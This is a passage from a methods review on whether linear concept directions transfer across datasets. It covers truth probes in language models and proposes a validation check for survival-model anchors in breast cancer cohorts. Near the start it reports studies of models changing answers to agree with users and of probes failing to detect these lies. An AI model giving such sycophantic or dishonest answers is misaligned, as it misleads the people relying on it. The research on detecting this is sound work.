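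*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) covered more kinds of truth and used a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. Classifiers transferred well among five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds, and ethics. They failed on two kinds of lie. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with the user. In the other, the user had asked the model to be dishonest, so a true statement went against the user's expectations. Their AUC on these lies was about 0.55. Classifiers trained on the second kind of lie had an AUC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of statement, well below chance.

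Even so, one classifier trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each of them. Azizian and colleagues found that training on six tasks did not help with the seventh, but their classifier trained on all seven was only slightly worse than the specialised ones. Both results suggest that one direction can work on every kind of data even if no single dataset is enough to find it, and that finding it requires examples of each kind.

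One direction can separate true from false on many tasks even if the network has no single shared representation of truth. If seven tasks had seven perpendicular directions, their sum would still have a cosine of 0.38 with each of them. With groups 10 standard deviations apart, that is enough for nearly perfect detection on every task. Azizian and colleagues found that adding up the separate classifiers' weights worked about as well as training on all the tasks at once. Ying and colleagues extracted five perpendicular directions that each separated true from false in every domain they tested. Pushing the model's embeddings along a general direction made its answers slightly worse, while pushing them along domain-specific directions improved its answers. A direction can therefore detect a concept in many datasets even if the model doesn't use that direction to produce its answers.

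### Directions during a conversation

The same answer to a question can also change sides along a fixed direction when the text before the question changes. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated a "factual" direction in Google's Gemma 3 from yes-or-no questions with no preceding conversation. In one test, they then told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave a few examples of reversed answers. After that, false answers to new science questions lay on the factual side, and true answers lay on the other.

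The direction might have represented the answer the model was expected to give, which is normally the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore estimated it again with opposite-day examples in the training data, so that it had to separate true from false answers in both ordinary and opposite-day contexts. They then replayed one conversation in which a model discusses its own consciousness, and another in which it talks about spiritual energy and eventually describes itself as a god. Answers to general science questions mostly stayed on the same side of the direction, but answers to questions about the conversation's topic switched sides. The effect was much weaker when the text was clearly presented as a science fiction story.

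The direction stayed fixed throughout, so the experiment measures transfer accuracy, not agreement between directions. The embeddings of the relevant questions moved, but we can't tell whether a direction estimated late in the conversation would have pointed elsewhere. The experiment does show that a direction can pass a check on general questions and still fail on the relevant ones. Training on one kind of unusual context also didn't keep the direction from failing in another.

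### What makes transfer more likely

The most consistent pattern is that directions transfer better between datasets from similar sources. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) compared directions that separate human from machine writing in 16 datasets. The directions were closely aligned within a benchmark (a group of datasets built in the same way) and moderately aligned between benchmarks, and classifiers based on them transferred well. Transfer may be easier for machine-generated text than for other concepts if the models that write it leave similar traces whatever the topic.

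*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) found a sharper contrast. It used differences of means, which makes it the closest parallel to anchors among the language studies. Its directions point from correct answers towards hallucinations, which are statements made up by a model. Directions estimated within one dataset were largely the same, but those from different datasets were nearly perpendicular. The datasets might contain different types of hallucination, or the directions might reflect differences in format and labelling. The same problem would arise in medicine if two hospitals defined "heart failure" by different criteria, since their anchors could disagree because of differences in the patients or in the labels.

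Varied source data can also help. Poulis and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues in which truth classifiers transferred better after training on more than 40 datasets. Azizian and colleagues' mixtures of six tasks failed, which suggests that a handful is not always enough, particularly if the target is unlike all of them. A hospital may find it more practical to add some local examples. In the hallucination study, adding 500 examples from the new dataset raised the average AUC above 0.70.

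Transfer also depends on the layer. Concept vectors from Wikimedia worked better on Pascal in later layers, and truth directions still worked on negated statements only from the middle layers on. The best layer varies with the concept. Poulis and colleagues could read the truth of simple facts from early layers, but that of arithmetic statements only from much later ones, and transfer got worse as the statements required more steps of reasoning. Asking the model to judge whether a statement was correct changed the directions and could improve transfer between factual tasks. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the type of classifier. Poulis and colleagues summarise its results as strong transfer across simple logical changes and weaker transfer to question-answering datasets.

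Further training of a network can weaken transfer between datasets. Ying and colleagues compared Llama models before and after the training that turns them into chat assistants. Classifiers trained on ordinary truths detected answers changed to please the user with an AUC of 0.74 before this training, but afterwards with an AUC of only 0.62 in the 70B model and 0.59 in the 8B model. A hospital that updates its model would therefore have to repeat any comparison of anchor directions, even if its patients have not changed.

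Chen's networks are much smaller than any of these, so a cosine must be larger to be evidence of a shared direction. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.3 in the ten-dimensional SUPPORT embeddings, compared with 0.02 in the language model that Azizian and colleagues studied. A cosine of 0.3 between two hospitals' anchors would thus be no better than chance, although the same value in a language model would be clear evidence of a shared component.

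## Designing a check before anchors are reused

A hospital that wants to use published anchors can first compare them with anchors from its own patients. The Rotterdam and German breast cancer cohorts would suit a trial run because the data are public and Chen's example included no Rotterdam anchors. The experiment described here is a proposal with no results yet, and its numbers are planning calculations or invented examples.

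### The claim and the frozen encoder

Therneau argues in *External Validation* (2026) that the most important step in testing a survival model on new data is deciding what success means. If doctors will use a model only to find patients likely to die within six months, it doesn't matter whether the model distinguishes one-year survivors from three-year survivors.

Before looking at any German embeddings, the analyst should write down a specific claim to test, because "the anchors transfer" is too vague. The claim could be that the Rotterdam anchor for women with many affected nodes gives German patients nearly the same projections as the German anchor does, and that these projections rise with the number of nodes about as strongly as in Rotterdam. The analyst should also define "nearly" and "about" beforehand.

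The encoder has to stay fixed throughout. In a simulation in *Intervention anchors and scientific verification in synthetic vascular predictive representations*, You, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of predictors whose internal coordinates were rotated relative to each other. Each pair made identical predictions up to rounding error, but a change of size 1 along a coordinate, made without converting between the two systems, produced a typical error of 1.5. An anchor from one network is therefore meaningless in another's embedding space, even if both make the same predictions.

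The steps that prepare the inputs must also stay fixed. Therneau recommends summarising every feature early to catch problems such as a laboratory value recorded in different units. The German data list tumour size in millimetres, while the Rotterdam data use three categories. About 12% of the German tumours are grade 1, but the Rotterdam data include only grades 2 and 3. The analyst would convert the German sizes to the Rotterdam categories, standardise all features with the Rotterdam training averages, and determine whether the network receives size or grade, since descriptions of the data differ on this.

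### Four combinations of anchors and patients

Chen trained on all the node-positive Rotterdam patients. To estimate anchors in Rotterdam as well, the analyst needs patients whom the encoder has never seen. One possible split gives both cohorts anchor and visualisation sets of the same size:

| | Training | Anchors | Visualisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam (1,546) | 860 | 343 | 343 |
| GBSG (686) | none | 343 | 343 |

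The encoder then trains on little more than half of the Rotterdam patients, so the experiment would test the method rather than the network that Chen trained. Equal sizes are still worth using because they make sampling error similar in both cohorts.

The analyst then draws the plots for every combination of anchors and patients:

| | Rotterdam patients | German patients |
|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam anchors | the baseline at the source | a hospital reusing published anchors |
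| German anchors | the same transfer in reverse | Chen's arrangement |

Two plots in the same row use the same anchors on different patients, so a difference between them means the patients vary in different ways, and the anchors may still be sound. Plots in the same column show how the same patients project onto different anchors. Hospitals care most about this second comparison, which is also more precise because each German woman is projected twice and serves as her own control. The analyst can count how many women move by more than one heatmap column.

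The first plots should use each anchor's own centre of mass. The analyst can then repeat them using the centre of the plotted patients, since re-centring can change the projections even if the anchor stays the same.

The result could depend on the random split, so the analyst would repeat the whole procedure perhaps 20 times. Each repeat trains a new encoder with its own coordinates, so the analyst can't compare the anchors across repeats, only the cosines between Rotterdam and German anchors.

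### Matching the anchors and measuring agreement

The analyst chooses the number of clusters on the Rotterdam anchor patients, runs the same algorithm with that number on the German cohort, and then pairs each Rotterdam cluster with a different German cluster by the distance between their means.

Matching makes anchors look more alike than they are. In eight dimensions, a random direction has an average cosine of zero with any given anchor, but an average of about 0.3 with the closest of three unrelated anchors. Concept anchors avoid this problem because they need no clustering or matching, so the direction for "postmenopausal" is a useful addition to the experiment.

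To separate real differences from sampling error, the analyst splits each cohort's anchor patients in half and estimates the anchors in each of the four halves. The cosine between the two Rotterdam halves shows how much the anchor varies within Rotterdam, and the cosine between the two German halves does the same for Germany. Pairing each Rotterdam half with each German half gives four cosines between the cohorts. All six cosines compare anchors estimated from about 171 patients each. Comparing full-size anchors between cohorts with half-size anchors within them would be unfair, because anchors from smaller samples agree less well.

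Sampling error lowers every one of these cosines. If the errors are independent, a standard correction estimates what the cosine between the cohorts would be without them:

$$c = \frac{\bar c_{RG}}{\sqrt{c_{RR}\; c_{GG}}}$$

R and G stand for Rotterdam and Germany, and the numerator is the average of the four cosines between cohorts. Suppose the two halves of each cohort have a cosine of 0.985 with each other, and halves from different cohorts have an average cosine of 0.95. The corrected cosine is 0.95/0.985, or about 0.96, which is an angle of about 15 degrees. If the halves of one cohort had a cosine of only 0.5, the analyst should stop there, because that cohort doesn't determine the anchor well enough to compare it with anything.

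The analyst can bootstrap an interval for the corrected cosine by drawing patients at random with replacement and redoing the whole calculation, including the clustering and matching, perhaps 1,000 times. The analyst must resample within each half, because resampling before the split could put copies of the same patient in both halves and make the anchor look too stable. Bootstrap intervals can be unreliable for cosines close to 1, so it would be sensible to try the procedure on simulated clusters first.

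### Why finding no difference is not enough

If a test for a difference between the Rotterdam and German anchors gives a p-value of 0.4, the anchors could be nearly the same, or the cohorts could be too small to reveal a difference. With 20 patients in each cohort, almost any pair of anchors would pass this test.

In *A-calibration*, Simonsen and Waagepetersen (2025) fitted three survival models to random samples of the Rotterdam patients and tested them on the remaining patients. The model that used only age ranked patients poorly, with a concordance index of 0.58 compared with 0.67 for the best model. Yet D-calibration, a common test, gave it an average p-value of 0.34, so the test would accept it. D-calibration fills in censored patients' unknown survival times by assuming that the model is correct, which hides some of the model's errors.

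Simonsen and Waagepetersen's own test, A-calibration, avoids this assumption. It gave the age-only model an average p-value of 0.019, which is a rejection at the usual 5% level. But they suggest a 1% level for yes-or-no decisions, and at that level the age-only model would typically pass even this better test.

To show that two anchors are equivalent, the analyst has to assume they differ until the data show otherwise. The analyst first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, and concludes equivalence only if the confidence interval excludes every larger difference. A small study gives a wide interval, so under this rule the analyst draws no conclusion instead of declaring the anchors equivalent without enough evidence.

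The margin should come from how people will use the anchor. For heatmaps, a natural limit is how far a patient may move between columns. If an anchor turns by an angle θ and the centre of mass stays the same, no patient's projection can change by more than

$$\Delta = 2\sin(\theta/2)$$

This is the distance between the tips of the two anchors after scaling both to length 1. With seven columns between -1 and 1, each column is 0.29 wide, which leads to these margins:

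| Largest change allowed | Change in projection | Largest angle | Smallest cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| half a column | 0.14 | 8° | 0.99 |
| one column | 0.29 | 16° | 0.96 |
| two columns | 0.57 | 33° | 0.84 |

These margins are strict because they cover every possible patient. An analyst who only needs most patients to stay close could accept a larger angle.

The cohorts must be large enough to keep chance differences within the margin. Under the assumptions of the earlier sampling-error example, two anchors estimated from 343 patients each would typically differ by about 7 degrees by chance alone. The one-column margin of 16 degrees therefore seems realistic if the clusters are stable. But the corrected cosine of 0.96 from the invented example would not pass, because part of its interval would lie below 0.96, which is about the cosine of 16 degrees.

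### Comparing feature associations

The p-values in Chen's feature rankings depend on cohort size, so the analyst should compare effect sizes instead. For number of nodes, the effect size could be its correlation with the projection. Regression coefficients are a better choice when a feature's range differs between the cohorts, as it does for age.

Here too, the margin has to be realistic. With 343 patients in each cohort, the difference between two weak correlations has a standard error of about 0.076, so the 90% confidence interval normally used for a 5% equivalence test extends 0.13 to either side of the estimate. The experiment could not meet a margin of 0.1 even if the two estimated correlations were identical. An 80% chance of meeting that margin would require about 1,700 patients per cohort, more than either cohort has. With a margin of 0.2, the experiment would succeed about two times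 in three if the true difference were zero.

These calculations apply to comparisons between different groups of patients. When the analyst compares two anchors on the same German patients, the errors largely cancel, so the interval can be much narrower.

### Observed survival in each column

Chen's survival heatmaps show only what the network predicts. Royston and Altman describe a way to compare predictions with outcomes in risk groups, and the same steps work for groups of patients with similar projections:

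1. Use the Rotterdam baseline hazard and the network's risk score to predict a survival curve for every German patient.
2. Divide the patients into groups by their projection on the anchor.
3. Average the predicted curves within each group.
4. Draw the observed curve for each group on the same plot, using the Kaplan-Meier method, which estimates survival from data with censored patients.

Seven columns would be too many for 343 German patients, who would have about 150 events in total. Royston and Altman advise against using more than about five groups. They divide patients at the 16th, 50th and 84th percentiles, which here would give groups of about 55, 117, 117 and 55. In a group of 55, an observed survival of 60% has a standard error of at least 7 percentage points, so the plot would reveal only large errors.

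Therneau describes another method that gives a single number per group. The analyst adds up the events the model predicts for each patient during that patient's follow-up, then divides the number of events that occurred by this total. Therneau fitted a Cox model to all 2,982 Rotterdam patients and tested it on the German trial. The concordance index was almost unchanged, at 0.682 compared with 0.683 in Rotterdam, and the calibration slope was 1.02. But the trial had 299 events and the model predicted only 245, a ratio of 1.22 (95% interval 1.09 to 1.37).

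Royston and Altman's predictions for the same German patients had the opposite error, being slightly too pessimistic. They fitted their model only to node-positive patients, whereas nearly half of Therneau's Rotterdam patients had no affected nodes. The two models also used different features. The baseline survival behind a heatmap can therefore depend on which source patients the developer included, even when the ranking of patients hardly changes.

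The errors can be much larger when treatment improves. Therneau compared staging systems for amyloidosis, a disease in which abnormal proteins build up in organs. Systems from 2004 and 2015 ranked a later group of about 1,000 patients almost equally well, with concordance indices of 0.70 and 0.72. The survival curves published with the 2004 system implied 1,487 deaths within five years, and those from 2015 implied 506. Between 500 and 600 patients died. The 2004 total can exceed the number of patients because the method adds up hazards over each patient's follow-up. A survival heatmap built on the 2004 curves would have ranked the patients reasonably well but greatly underestimated their survival.

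### Controls

Random directions in BERT produced convincing patterns as often as single neurons did, so a clear heatmap is weak evidence for an anchor. The analyst can pick random groups of patients the same size as a cluster, subtract the centre of mass from each group's mean, and draw the same plots for, say, 1,000 of these directions. This is a harder comparison than purely random vectors, because the means of random groups tend to lie along the directions in which patients vary most. The anchor adds little if its association with the number of nodes is no stronger than that of a typical random direction.

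One control is to repeat the experiment with an untrained encoder, which has the same network design but random weights. If its anchors agree between the Rotterdam and German cohorts as well as the trained encoder's do, the agreement is no evidence that training mattered. The result can depend on the random weights, so this control needs several untrained networks.

A check that finds no shift is convincing only if it would have detected a real one. To test this, the analyst can create a shift with a known cause by resampling the Rotterdam anchor patients so that 30% instead of 59% are postmenopausal. The check should detect that the anchors have moved, and reweighting the resampled patients back to 59% should restore the original anchors.

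A second version imitates a laboratory difference. The analyst could multiply every Rotterdam oestrogen receptor level by 0.58, which lowers the average to match the German one, and encode the same women again. Any shift in their embeddings would come only from the changed measurements. If that shift resembles the difference between the real cohorts, a laboratory difference becomes a plausible but unproven explanation.

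### Detecting a shift without outcomes

A hospital can look for a shift before it has observed any outcomes, for example with a classifier that predicts each patient's cohort, like the one used for reweighting. The analyst trains it on some patients from both cohorts and measures its AUC on the rest. A higher AUC means the cohorts overlap less.

For example, the average German patient was 0.18 standard deviations below the average Rotterdam patient on Royston and Altman's risk score. A classifier that used only this score to tell the cohorts apart would have an AUC of about 0.55. If someone had left the German tumour sizes in millimetres, a classifier using size would reach an AUC near 1, which would expose the mistake.

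It helps to train two classifiers to distinguish the cohorts, one on the original features and one on the embeddings. If only the first succeeds, the cohorts differ in something the encoder mostly ignores. Neither classifier uses outcomes, so neither can detect that a new drug has changed survival. A high AUC also does not prove that the anchors have moved, since a uniform shift leaves newly estimated anchors unchanged.

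A classifier uses all dimensions together. To examine one anchor, the analyst can use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the distributions of projections onto that anchor in the two cohorts. For every value from -1 to 1, the test computes the share of patients in each cohort whose projections fall below that value. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares.

*Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, 2023) applies this test to images. It maps an image network's embeddings into the embedding space of CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space, so the word "indoors" can supply a direction without any example images. Images from ObjectNet, a collection of photographs taken in people's homes, had significantly higher similarities to "indoors" than images from ImageNet. The paper suggests monitoring a list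 of concepts and automatically flagging those that shift.

Their result also shows that a check can flag a direction that is still valid. ObjectNet does contain more indoor photographs, so we should expect a shift along a sound "indoors" direction. In a hospital, a shift along an age anchor could simply mean that the patients are older.

Whether the test flags a gap also depends on sample size. With 343 patients per cohort, the test detects a gap of about 10 percentage points at the 5% level, roughly what a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation would produce. With 50,000 images per dataset, it detects a gap of less than one point. A monitoring system should therefore report the size of the gap and set a margin for how large a gap is acceptable.

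### How much of the model the probe data can recover

Ramaswamy and colleagues propose a test of whether a probe dataset is suitable for explaining a model. They kept a scene classifier's encoder and replaced its last layer with one trained on the probe images to reproduce the original predictions. The new layer matched 63.7% of the predictions with Pascal and 75.7% with ADE20k. They regard these figures as upper bounds on how much of the model an explanation from each dataset could account for. The figure was 89.3% for a bird classifier whose probe images were much like its training images.

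The bounds are probably less strict than they appear. The classifier distinguishes 365 scenes, and Pascal's training set has about 6,000 images, or 17 per scene on average. ADE20k has nearly twice as many images, so some of the gap between the two figures could come from the number of images rather than their content. A fairer comparison would also refit the layer on equally small samples of the model's own training images.

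An analyst would learn almost nothing about DeepSurv from the test. Its last layer is a weighted sum of a few coordinates, so ordinary regression would recover the weights exactly from about ten patients in almost any cohort. A more useful version measures how well the anchors alone reproduce the risk score. The analyst regresses the score on the patients' projections in each cohort and compares the share of variation explained. If the three Rotterdam anchors explained 90% in Rotterdam and 60% in Germany, the German patients' risk scores would vary in ways that these anchors don't capture.

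### Patients whom the anchors do not describe

You et al. propose withholding an interpretation where the anchors don't support one. Unlike Chen's anchors, each of theirs records how a known intervention changes the embedding. The anchors' span is the part of the embedding space made up of all the directions that combinations of them can produce. The method splits any change in an embedding into a part inside the span, which it interprets, and a part outside, which it reports as unknown.

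Reporting the part outside the anchors' span as zero would be a mistake. In one simulation with three dimensions and two anchors, the third direction was reversed. Both anchors still passed every check because neither pointed in that direction. Tests along randomly chosen axes found the fault only when they included the third axis, which four tests would do 80% of the time.

Anchors can also span a direction too weakly to be useful. When You and colleagues shrank two of three anchors to a hundredth of their length, the typical error rose from 0.008 to 0.59, although the anchors still spanned the whole space. The study used simulated data with linear relations and did not test a change of population, so it supports the logic of withholding but doesn't show how well withholding would work in a hospital.

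The same logic exposes a limit of Chen's anchors. The cluster anchors, weighted by the clusters' shares of the anchor data, always add up to zero. Three anchors therefore span at most a plane, even if the embeddings have eight dimensions. For a patient with embedding v, measured from the centre of mass, the share that the anchors can describe is

$$s = \frac{\|Pv\|^2}{\|v\|^2}$$

where Pv is the part of v that lies in the plane. Suppose the plane consists of the first two coordinates and a patient is at (0.3, 0.4, 1.2). The squared length is 1.69, of which 0.25 lies in the plane, so the anchors describe only 15% of how this patient differs from the average. The patient's projection cannot exceed 0.39 on any of the anchors. A heatmap would put them in one of the middle columns, with nothing to show that most of what is unusual about them lies elsewhere.

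A hospital could calculate this share for each of its patients and compare the results with those from the source cohort. It could then withhold the interpretation for any patient whose share falls below the source cohort's 5th percentile. If far more than 5% of the hospital's patients fall below that limit, its patients vary in ways that the published anchors were not designed to capture.

### What current validation studies check

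Validation studies can test a model's predictions in a second country without testing its explanation there. For example, in *Interpretable machine learning prognostication of gastroenteropancreatic neuroendocrine tumors*, Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained six survival models, including DeepSurv, on 236 Chinese patients with tumours of the digestive system. They then tested the models on another 101 patients from the same hospital and on 51,225 patients from SEER, an American cancer registry.

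The predictions transferred fairly well. The model that did best in China had a concordance index of 0.84 there and 0.72 in the American SEER data, with calibration slopes between 0.90 and 1.06. DeepSurv ranked the American patients most accurately, with a concordance index of 0.74, down from 0.81 in China.

Fan and colleagues explained the best Chinese model using SHAP, which divides each prediction among the features, but applied it only to the 101 Chinese test patients. The five most important features included Ki-67, a measure of how fast tumour cells divide. SEER does not record Ki-67, so they assigned each American patient a value of 3%, 10% or 40% based on tumour grade. They interpret the Chinese ranking as a sign that Ki-67 carries information beyond grade, but the American values cannot, because they were derived from grade. The external validation therefore supports the predictions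 but does not test this part of the explanation.

When the Chinese training patients were resampled 1,000 times, the five leading features stayed in the top ten of the ranking at least 89% of the time. This is useful evidence that the ranking is stable within one hospital, but resampling the same patients does not test whether it holds in another country.

One study cannot show how common this gap is, but the guides to validation do little to close it. Royston and Altman list seven methods, all of which assess how well the model fits or predicts. For a Cox model, one of them also partly tests the explanation, because it checks whether each feature's weight has changed. A neural network has no single weight for each feature, so its explanation needs a separate check.

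Developers would also have to publish more. To run the experiment proposed here, a hospital needs the encoder and its scaling constants, the centre of mass, the anchors, and the mean, spread and share of each cluster. For the survival plots, it also needs the baseline survival curve, which Royston and Altman say is extremely rare in publications.

### Choosing what to do with the anchors

The hospital can reach different decisions about different anchors from the same model. Data from the German patients might support the anchor for women with many affected nodes but not the one for younger women. If an anchor passes the check and only the predicted survival is wrong, the hospital can keep the feature heatmap and re-estimate the baseline hazard from local outcomes. It would then need to test the corrected predictions on new patients.

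Before using the table below, the hospital should correct any known measurement errors in the original values.

| Result of the check | Decision |
|---|---|
| The anchors agree within the margin, the feature associations do too, and the anchors describe most patients about as well as at the source | Reuse the anchor with its published centre of mass |
| The anchors agree, but outside evidence shows that equipment shifts all embeddings by about the same amount | Re-centre on the hospital's own patients |
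| The anchors disagree, reweighting the source patients brings them into agreement, and the hospital has too few patients for its own anchors | Reweight the source patients |
| The anchors disagree, the group exists in the hospital, and there are enough local patients | Re-estimate the anchor, and draw the plots with other patients |
| The group is absent, or the anchor does no better than random directions | Abandon the anchor |
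| The confidence interval includes differences both smaller and larger than the margin | Collect more patients before deciding |
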